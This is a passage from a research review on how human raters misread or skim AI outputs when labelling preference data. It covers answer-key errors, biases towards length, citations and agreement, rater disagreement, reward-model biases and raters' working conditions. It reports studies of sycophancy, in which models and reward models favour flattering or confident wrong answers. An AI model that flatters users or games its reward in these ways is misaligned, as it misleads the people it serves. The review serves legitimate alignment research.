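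These counts are weak evidence about how many errors each group would catch. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more chances to mention accuracy. Both groups most often named ease of understanding as the deciding factor.

The experts often disagreed about which answer was better. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much each expert valued qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which would make many of the disagreements matters of preference. The study had no gold labels, so we can't tell how many errors the experts overlooked.

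In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, compared their own labels with those of 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models given the same written rules.

On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61. All the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement with each other averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On both sets of tasks, the crowdworkers agreed with the students less than recent models did.

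These tasks had no gold label either, and part of the disagreement came from unclear rules, so the disagreement doesn't establish that the crowdworkers read badly. In one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Having seen the texts before may have helped them, but several models with no memory of the first round also improved, to between 0.54 and 0.64.

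Unclear rules affected everyone, so they don't explain why crowdworkers did worse than the students and the models. The crowdworkers may have made less effort, had less background in politics, or both, but the study did not separate these reasons. The students had no practice with the rules and did not discuss hard cases, so a properly trained team would probably have agreed more than the students did.

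### When the answer key is wrong

As with GPQA, some apparent mistakes come from errors in the gold labels. Findeis and colleagues built a set of 116 grade-school maths problems that GPT-4o had apparently failed to solve. They checked the official answers and found that two were wrong and GPT-4o's were right. An AI rater that preferred GPT-4o's solutions on those two problems would have been marked wrong for a correct judgment.

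The same thing happened with far harder problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Specialists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The team converted the answers to numbers so that a program could compare the model's with the specialists'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, but the team had at first marked several of those 49 wrong. When the team went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions matched the model's answers in all of these cases.

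The specialists had the right expertise but made mistakes in long calculations. Nobody misread the model's output, because the program compared only final answers. A rater who relied on the specialists' solutions would have rejected correct work, however carefully they read it. To find the mistakes, the rater would have had to redo much of the calculation.

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose that 4 percent of the answers in a key are wrong. Those errors account for about one in eleven apparent failures if a model makes real mistakes on 40 percent of the questions, but about two thirds if it makes real mistakes on only 2 percent. The model in Chandra and colleagues' study seems to have reached that stage, since it had one failure left after they corrected several solutions.

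Training a model on labels like these would penalise it for correct answers, most often on questions where the model answers more accurately than the people who wrote the key. Researchers can limit the damage by rechecking the key whenever a strong model's answer differs from it, as Chandra and colleagues did. This works well for a calculation with one right answer, but it is harder for a summary or an essay, where the people rechecking may themselves disagree.

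### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

In each study with known errors, someone who had checked more carefully than the raters, or who had written the errors, decided what was wrong. The outputs were also short (five or eight sentences for Findeis's answers, one line for a hotel highlight), so these studies test raters on much less text than a long technical report contains. None of the researchers asked raters what they thought a passage meant, which would have been the most direct way to tell whether a rater had misread it or skipped a check.

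Planted errors give the firmest gold labels, but, as Leike warned, they may not resemble the errors that models make. A planted error usually replaces one true detail with a false one. Natural errors in summaries are more varied. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined the errors that four language models failed to find and sorted them into four kinds:

- a detail that is true but absent from the source;
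- a detail that is false and absent from the source;
- a detail that the summary has altered;
- two correct details that the summary has combined wrongly, as when it applies the word "groundbreaking" to some research although the source used it of the space mission.

True but unsupported details were the most common kind of error for every model. The researchers then asked people to replace such details with similar but false ones, for example by naming a different British city as the site of a protest. The models had missed all the original errors, yet they caught 88.1 percent of the replacements. Their knowledge had apparently made the true details look supported. People may well make the same mistake when a summary agrees with what they already believe. If so, a test with planted falsehoods would overstate how careful they are.

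Planting errors also removes differences in style that can mislead a rater. Findeis and colleagues took both answers in each LongFact pair from the same model and tried to keep the style unchanged. But their programming test paired correct reference programs with faulty ones that GPT-4 had written while trying to get them right. AI raters that could not run the code chose the correct program only 26 to 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the AI raters favoured text that resembled their own. The comparison is loose because programming is a different task from checking facts, but it shows how badly raters can do when they prefer the style of the wrong answer.

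Some planted errors may be harder to catch than natural ones. Nothing alerts a reader to a changed date in an otherwise accurate paragraph, whereas a model that doesn't know a subject may also write vaguely about it or contradict itself. But researchers can count natural errors only after somebody has found them. DeFacto's labels missed hundreds of errors that people later found with a model's help, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected labels probably still miss some.

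## Signs of shallow reading in preference data and reward models

Most preference pairs have no gold label, but researchers can still look for features of an answer that predict whether raters will choose it. If superficial features such as length predict choices well, raters may not be reading closely. But raters may also like longer answers for their length, or the longer answers may be better.

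### Length and formatting

Some of the best-studied labels come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran the site, introduced a ranking that tries to separate style from substance. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) − γ(z_A − z_B)))

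Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the models that wrote the two answers, z measures a feature such as length, and γ is its weight. If γ is zero, the feature makes no difference once we know which models wrote the answers. The ranking changed when LMSYS added length and formatting to the formula. Arena found that length had the largest effect, while headers, lists and bold type had much smaller ones.

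These effects are modest in any single vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a similar French site, measures each feature in standard deviations, so γ gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. *RSI Arena* (2026) lists Arena's published weight for length as 0.249 and reports 0.169 and 0.394 from two rounds of its own voting. If these weights use the same scale, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would have a 54 to 60 percent chance of winning. The lowest estimate is also compatible with no effect.

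A positive weight on length doesn't prove that voters preferred length itself, because a longer answer may include a step that the shorter one left out. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of emotional tone, acknowledges the same problem, since answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better.

Some evidence suggests that voters prefer longer answers when the length is useful. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that can search the web. The weight for length was 0.334 across all questions but only 0.156 when the user wanted to look up a fact. If voters simply took length as a sign of effort, we might expect it to help about equally in both cases.

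A better test changes the style of an answer and keeps its content fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Since rewriting can introduce other changes, they had the model rewrite each new version to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote was −0.12, so people mildly disliked these features when the content stayed the same.

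Lists were an exception. The reward models in the study strongly preferred them and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs, so people must usually have preferred lists too. In the reward models' training data, raters also chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had one. Since people preferred lists even when the content was fixed, they seem to really like them, which is reasonable because lists are easier to scan.

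Raters can also favour style because they overlook problems with the content. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When judges scored several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict, the AI judges' ratings improved noticeably, especially on accuracy, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not improve significantly. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors and merely cared more about style, a separate score for accuracy should have helped. They probably missed many of the errors, as Hosking's crowdworkers did.

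### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a useful test because a reader can see them without knowing whether they are any good. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win, with a weight of 0.209. They then used a language model to judge whether each cited web page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was attached to, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

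Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The most likely explanation is that voters didn't spend the time, since most people casually trying out two chatbots have little reason to check every source. It would be wrong to call this a comprehension failure, because a voter who never opens the link hasn't misunderstood the page. It isn't an access limit either, because voters could have read the evidence. However, some of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the topic but did not quite back the claim, and even a voter who opened one might have missed the difference.

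Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational. Models that search more widely cite more pages, but they may also write fuller answers. For one model, a version that took in more search results won 63.9 percent of its votes, while a version that took in fewer won 57.6 percent. Researchers could settle the question by replacing good links with irrelevant ones, leaving the text alone, and seeing whether votes change.

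### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. The researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those comparisons.

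Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of raters' choices, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

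However, raters are right to prefer an answer that agrees with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI judge to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The judge matched the researchers' own verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92 percent of the time. The researchers then subtracted the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed less with the user than the rejected answer did from the share in which it agreed more.

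This gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The table gives the gap for some kinds of claim, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
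| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual claims, raters in every dataset favoured agreement more when the claim was valid than when it was contested, as we would expect of attentive raters. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where the voters had written the questions themselves. Someone who asks whether they were right to snub a friend, and prefers the answer that says yes, has probably understood both answers. Reading more carefully would not change that vote, though having someone else judge the answers might. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, raises the possibility that the person who writes a prompt should not also judge the answers.

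Sharma and colleagues wrote messages in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and showed crowdworkers two replies, one that convincingly agreed and one that explained the mistake. As far as anyone knew, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconception themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

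The crowdworkers probably made those mistakes because they lacked the relevant knowledge and the researchers did not let them search the web. The test was also unusually hard because, for each misconception, the team generated 4,096 replies that agreed with it and used a reward model to pick the most appealing one.

### When raters disagree

Raters who judge the same pair of responses often disagree. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, three crowdworkers judged each HH-RLHF pair, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

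*Diverging Preferences* reports similar results for two more recent datasets. Chance-corrected agreement, measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. After excluding pairs where every rater saw at most a slight difference, the researchers found that raters favoured opposite answers in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

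Expertise does not remove the problem. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time on a five-point scale. Yet using the experts' labels instead of the crowdworkers' did not change the ranking of the six models in the dataset. Many disagreements cancel out when researchers average thousands of votes to rank a few models. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the disagreements affect it more.

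To find out why raters disagreed, the *Diverging Preferences* team examined 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One answer described the program in the first person, and the other displayed the prompt its users would see. Both are fair readings of the request, so raters could disagree without either being wrong.

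Errors leave more room for misreading, because one rater may notice a mistake that another misses. But the team inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. If someone chose the shorter answer because they had given up reading the longer one, the team would have recorded a disagreement about length. The 14 and 24 percent figures are therefore not upper limits on how often misreading played a part.

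Differences in taste also can't explain why people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, we would see this result if each person had a settled preference but chose against it one time in five, since two choices would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

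That is a lot of noise, and it implies that some of the disagreement between raters is noise too. The noise may not come from poor reading, though. People's choices were less consistent when they had called an answer only slightly better, and someone who barely prefers one answer can easily change their mind.

A preference based on the order of the answers is another clue, since coming second doesn't make an answer better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1 percent difference in favour of the second answer. The researchers suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. De Langis and colleagues randomised the positions and found no preference for either side.

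### What people look at before they choose

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded reading directly by tracking the eyes of 24 people with master's degrees as they judged pairs of model answers. The answers averaged only 58 words, and participants could skip prompts they did not know enough about. Even so, their eyes never rested on about half of the words.

This is less serious than it sounds, because practised readers often skip short and predictable words without losing the meaning. Participants also spent slightly longer per word on the answers the original dataset marked as worse, so they were not dismissing those answers at a glance. Confusing writing may have slowed them down.

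De Langis and colleagues tracked mouse movements and found a similar figure, with people pausing on about 55 percent of the words in the responses. They skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Raters who agreed with each other had covered 58 percent of the words, compared with 57 percent for raters who disagreed. The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings, but two people who both skip the last paragraph can miss the same mistake and still agree.

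Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track where 59 crowdworkers looked as they asked models about topics they did not know well. On average, participants paid most attention to the early part of each answer, and some barely read the answers at all. These were the better participants, since the team had already removed 24 others after checking how much of the text people had looked at and how well they summarised the conversation.

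Uneven attention would help explain what Lambert calls prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the rater's choice too much. Uneven attention can also reflect a choice the rater has already made. In de Langis's study, people went back to the response they eventually chose in 38 percent of trials and to the one they rejected in 25 percent, perhaps to confirm a decision.

Chang and colleagues found that reading behaviour predicted choices better than the text did. Reward models given only the questions and answers predicted choices correctly about 55 percent of the time, while a model that also used eye and mouse movements reached 64 percent. The 64 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the team selected the most useful features using all the data, including the test data. The text also offered little to predict from, because the answers came from strong models and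 rarely contained mistakes obvious to a newcomer.

Time alone is less informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the time raters took on a MultiPref pair was only a weak sign of how strongly they preferred one answer. In de Langis's study, raters who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word versus 315. A slow rating can come from a careful reader or a confusing pair, so developers can't remove bad labels just by discarding the fastest ones.

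### How reward models score long, confident and flattering answers

A reward model learns whatever patterns help it predict the labels, including patterns that raters never intended. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model can become significantly biased towards a format when less than 1 percent of its training data is biased. A reward model can also fail to reflect disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed, even if the training data included every rater's label.

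Reward models can have stronger biases than people do. Across the five features in their rewriting experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. The people in this experiment had not labelled the training data, so part of the gap could come from differences between them and the original labellers. But a reward model may also turn a weak pattern in its data into a general rule.

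A preference for length used to be the best-known of these biases. In 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* introduced a correction for an AI judge that favoured long answers. The correction estimated what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, and it raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Newer reward models often have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four newer ones, most of them near the top of a public ranking. For each grade-school maths problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words.

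They also tested how confidence and flattery affect the reward model, using multiple-choice questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. For confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model preferred it to a wrong one. For flattery, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions the reward model otherwise got right.

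| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, normal length | Prefers correct answer, padded | Drop when correct answer is hedged | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

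DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the answers were of similar length, so its 83.7 percent score when the correct answer was padded came from the added length. It would presumably favour a padded wrong answer too, though Fein and colleagues did not test that pairing. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. More encouragingly, *WorldPM* (2025) reports that reward models gradually overcome length bias as developers scale up their training.

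The bias towards confidence is more consistent. On the maths questions, every reward model scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one more than half the time. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one was better, but the models scored the confident one higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Hosking's crowdworkers also missed more errors in assertive answers, so human ratings are a plausible source of this bias.

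Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias related to length and confidence without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on, for example, hedged and plain answers, took the average difference, and subtracted that component before the model produced its score. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. The average penalty for hedging fell close to zero in all five models.

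The same method failed for flattery. When it made a reward model less likely to favour agreement with mistaken users, it also made the model less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. The two kinds of agreement are apparently hard to separate inside the model. This makes sense if, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, raters often prefer agreement because the user is correct, and the reward model learns to favour agreement in general. In that case, a reward model could learn to favour flattering wrong answers even if its raters had read carefully and chosen well.

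## How rating work is organised, and how much still depends on it

Many of the mistakes raters made in the studies so far seem to come from haste, but raters rarely set their own pace. AI developers usually buy ratings from outside firms, which decide how long a rater has for each task.

The developers are in a hurry too, because they want ratings of outputs from the model they are currently training or a closely related one. Those ratings improve the model more than ratings of other models' outputs do. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with a new batch of ratings each week. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, so they count on the later ones.

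### Minutes per task

Some of the most detailed figures on American raters come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people who did data work for AI systems and interviewed 15 of them. Many rated search results or chatbot answers, while others moderated or wrote content. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour.

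Sixty-nine percent of respondents had employers who set an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects recalled a manager warning the team to get its times down or lose the work, because the firm had not yet secured the project.

A former worker on the rating platform Outlier described projects with a target of five minutes per task, even though some texts were as long as an essay. At Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed, a rater could read about 1,200 words in that time, with none left to grade the text or write the required feedback. On some projects, a task expired if the worker exceeded the maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it. A rater who checked videos for another firm, Telus, reported being paid for only five minutes when a task estimated at five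 minutes took ten.

Under rules like these, reading a long text carefully costs the rater money, so some raters avoid long texts. More than 60 percent reported at least occasionally skipping a task or passing it to someone else because the time allowed was too short, and 33 percent did so every week. As a result, long texts may end up with the raters most willing to skim.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found their respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. They asked for opinions about time limits but did not measure accuracy. But contractors made similar complaints when they worked on Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report that contractors reviewed Bard's answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

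Raters may also have nobody to ask when they don't understand something. Stiennon and colleagues answered their raters' questions in a shared chat room, which probably helped produce the high agreement they reported. By contrast, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies Google with raters, banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey about pay and conditions. The firm later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97 percent accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions.

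Some of this work also involves violent or abusive material, but the idea that distress biases raters' choices is still a hypothesis without measurements.

### Rating outside one's own subject

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for the GlobalLogic contractors who evaluated Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, under the earlier guidelines contractors were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new guidance was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the prompt contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

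One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google answered that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only judging what they understood.

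Google's defence is reasonable if it keeps ratings of style separate from ratings of accuracy and uses the notes to decide which accuracy ratings to discount. If the process produces a single overall score, the guidance would probably add to the bias towards smoother prose, because a rater who knows no statistics can judge the layout and clarity of the two drug-trial summaries but not the hazard ratio. Google's statement also implies that these ratings mainly evaluate Gemini and do not train it directly. Misreadings would then distort Google's assessment of the model, which could still affect training if Google uses that assessment to choose between versions.

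The problem extends beyond one firm. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 percent of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. "Regularly" includes about once a month, but 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more. Many workers complained of vague or constantly changing instructions, so inadequate training does not always mean ignorance of the subject. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work.

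### Contractors who give the work to a chatbot

A rater with five minutes to grade an essay can save time by having AI do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors were fired for using AI to do their work. The work included evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), and internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even tools for detecting AI-written text.

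The firings don't show how common the practice is, because they include only the people who were caught. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in ratings than in writing. A reviewer can examine the wording of an essay pasted from a chatbot, but a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then selects that answer leaves almost no evidence.

A rating produced this way may well be more accurate than the contractor's own, since the best AI raters in Findeis and colleagues' test were at least as good as the human ones. The harm is that the developer records it as a human judgment. The developer may then use it to check whether an AI rater agrees with people, when the check really compares two models that could make the same mistakes.

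### From crowdworkers to specialists

Developers have been hiring people with more expertise. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor described recruiters sending many LinkedIn messages to people who had humanities doctorates, or whose profiles mentioned writing or editing, to find staff for Google's AI projects. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (November 2025) described firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 percent of them in the United States.

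Raters with doctorates don't always rate answers in their own field. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 an hour or more, while generalists doing the same kind of work started at $16. A biologist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, apart from one task, people with doctorates did the same work as everyone else. On Outlier, a reviewer from outside the field marked down a business specialist's response.

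Pay also varies too much for "specialist" to mean one thing. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms were advertising to US residents on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, these ran from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Advertised rates may differ from what people earn, but at $300 an hour, having someone read a 4,000-word report once would cost about $85.

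The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, adds that specialised, highly paid tasks are rare, and that most of the workers its researcher interviewed did general work for as little as A$6 a day. But its examples are drawing boxes on images and annotating audio, so we can learn little from them about the people who read long text.

### Written scoring guides

Many specialists now spend their time writing down what a good answer must contain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", explains why. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check the result, which lets a model learn by trial and error. A financial analysis has no such test, so AI companies paid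 professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria that could serve as one.

The feature follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred people working on it. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a long list of criteria describing what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model the work was for or what it was meant to achieve, and the project was cancelled within days.

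Her next project was closer to ordinary rating. She judged conversations between a chatbot and its users on points such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The induction meeting began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she then worked until she had to sleep. So a rater who is given hours to write a guide can still face time pressure on another project at the same firm.

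Once a guide exists, a person or a model can apply it. Fortune describes Mercor's contractors using detailed guides to grade AI-written financial memos and legal briefs. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that developers use such guides to teach models and to evaluate their responses. It also reports that strict non-disclosure agreements cover the contractors' work.

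### How much training still relies on human ratings

Nobody outside the leading developers knows what share of their training depends on people reading outputs. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Several other sources of feedback compete with human raters. Leike wrote in 2024 that models help supervise other models by serving as reward models, judging outputs in constitutional AI (a method in which a model applies written principles), and monitoring systems after release. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the process and notes that many newcomers already use it to avoid the expense of human ratings.

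Developers can also create preference pairs automatically. For a maths problem, they can label a correct solution as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers can ask a model for the poem with and without the letter rule, and label the first version as preferred. Nobody has to read either poem, but the label only reflects whether the model received the rule. In this example, the poem that follows the rule also happens to be the better one.

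People still do a good deal of reading. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some highly personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Lambert says professional workforces are producing the datasets for the most popular language models, and that much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and very hard tasks. So human reading remains part of training at some leading companies, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it accounts for most of the feedback or a small fraction.

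### Does comprehension matter less, or has it moved?

On one view, these changes make raters' comprehension matter less than it used to. Where a program checks the final answer, smooth prose doesn't raise a model's score. Elsewhere, a scoring guide can make the reading easier. For the drug trial, a statistician might write the criterion "states that the trial did not establish an effect on returns to hospital". Graders then know what to look for in the summaries, much as QuALITY's readers did, and don't need to understand confidence intervals. The statistician reads the report only once, however many summaries the model writes.

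Another view is that the problem has moved to the people who write the guides. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of each of 100 reports. If a different rater marks each summary, and each has a 20 percent chance of misreading the report, about 200 of the 1,000 marks will be wrong, but they will be scattered, and most marks on nearly every report will be right. Real raters often share mistakes, so their errors would be less scattered. If specialists instead write one guide per report and misread 5 percent of the reports, 50 marks will be wrong, but these will be all ten marks on each of five reports, so training will consistently push the model towards the specialist's mistake. A guide also covers only the errors its writer thought of, so a summary that invents a side effect could still get full marks.

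The same difficulty arises when developers decide whether to trust AI raters, because comparing them with human raters can be misleading. Of the outputs that Hosking and colleagues generated without a tone instruction, crowdworkers marked 4.3 percent as containing a factual error, and the researchers marked 20.3 percent. If the researchers were right, an AI rater that found every error would disagree with the crowdworkers on at least 16 percent of outputs, while one that approved everything would disagree on only 4.3 percent. A developer who chose the AI rater that best matched the crowdworkers would therefore pick the one that found no errors.

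The first view is more convincing for programming and for maths problems with a single answer, although the corrected solutions in *TheoPhysEval* show that someone still has to get the answer key right. For legal briefs, financial memos and summaries of technical reports, the second view seems more accurate, because someone must understand the material before writing criteria for it. Specialists with hours probably misread less often than crowdworkers with five minutes. But the specialists' mistakes reach more of the training data, and the secrecy around their work makes it hard for outsiders to know how many they make.

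## What theory says about training on misread text

Outsiders can calculate how a given number and kind of rating mistakes would affect a reward model, even though they cannot count the mistakes in a developer's actual ratings.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that a rater who reads two outputs correctly would prefer A to B with probability p. Suppose also that the rater sometimes slips and records the opposite choice, with a probability e that is the same for every pair. The label then favours A with probability

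q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.25, then q is 0.65. Most labels still favour A, so with enough of them the reward model ranks the two outputs correctly. But the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 without slips to 0.62 with them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this gap as the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

The developer also needs more labels. Someone who knows e can recover p from q by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. Here the divisor is 0.5, which doubles any sampling error in q. Offsetting that takes four times as many labels, because sampling error halves only when the number of labels quadruples. The full increase in this example is 5.7 times, because votes that split 65 to 35 also vary more from sample to sample than votes that split 80 to 20. The factor of four comes from 1/(1 − 2e)², which *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan,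 2024) also derives for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Flip rate e | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap | Labels needed, by the general factor | Labels needed for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 4× | 5.7× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× | 38.5× |

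At a flip rate of 50 percent the labels contain no information, and no number of them would help.

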